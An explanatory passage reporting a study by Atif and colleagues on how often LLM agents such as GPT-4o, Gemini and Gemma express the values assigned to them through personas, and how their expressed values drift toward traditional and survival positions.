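The agents' values were stable, but most agents never expressed the values they were assigned. Under a more lenient measure, which accepts a balanced position from an agent assigned to one end of a scale, the figures rose only to 52.5%, 47.5% and 37.1%. The odds of failure were three to five times as high for agents instructed to be persuasive. Atif and colleagues suspect that an agent trying to win an argument falls back on general habits of persuasion from its training.

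A later test used 82 of the personas, with details such as age, country and religion removed so that only the values remained. The share of agents that clearly expressed their assigned values was now 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of personas. The smaller group covered all combinations of values evenly, whereas the full group had more personas with balanced positions, which the agents found harder to maintain. Even so, the rise for GPT-4o and Gemini is large enough to suggest that a detailed life story can make agents express their assigned values less clearly.

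A language model's judgment of someone's values is also uncertain, and Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate. They measured what agents said in discussions, but an agent might express one set of values and act on another.

If many agents ignore their assigned values, an experiment will underestimate how much values matter. Suppose every agent that really wants clips makes clips and every agent that really wants staples makes staples. If researchers assign each agent one of these goals, but only 44% of each group adopt it and the rest behave in the same default way, the distance D_t between the two groups will be 0.44 instead of 1.

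The failures also tended toward traditional and survival values. At the start, 10.3% of the personas combined the two. By the end, the judge placed 18.4% of the GPT-4o agents, 37.2% of the Gemini agents and 39.2% of the Gemma agents in this category. Many of these agents had started with a balanced position on the scale from survival to self-expression. Agents with different assigned values can therefore end up expressing the same ones. If two towns of such agents developed in the same way, it might be because their inhabitants wanted the same things all along, rather than because different values required the same means.
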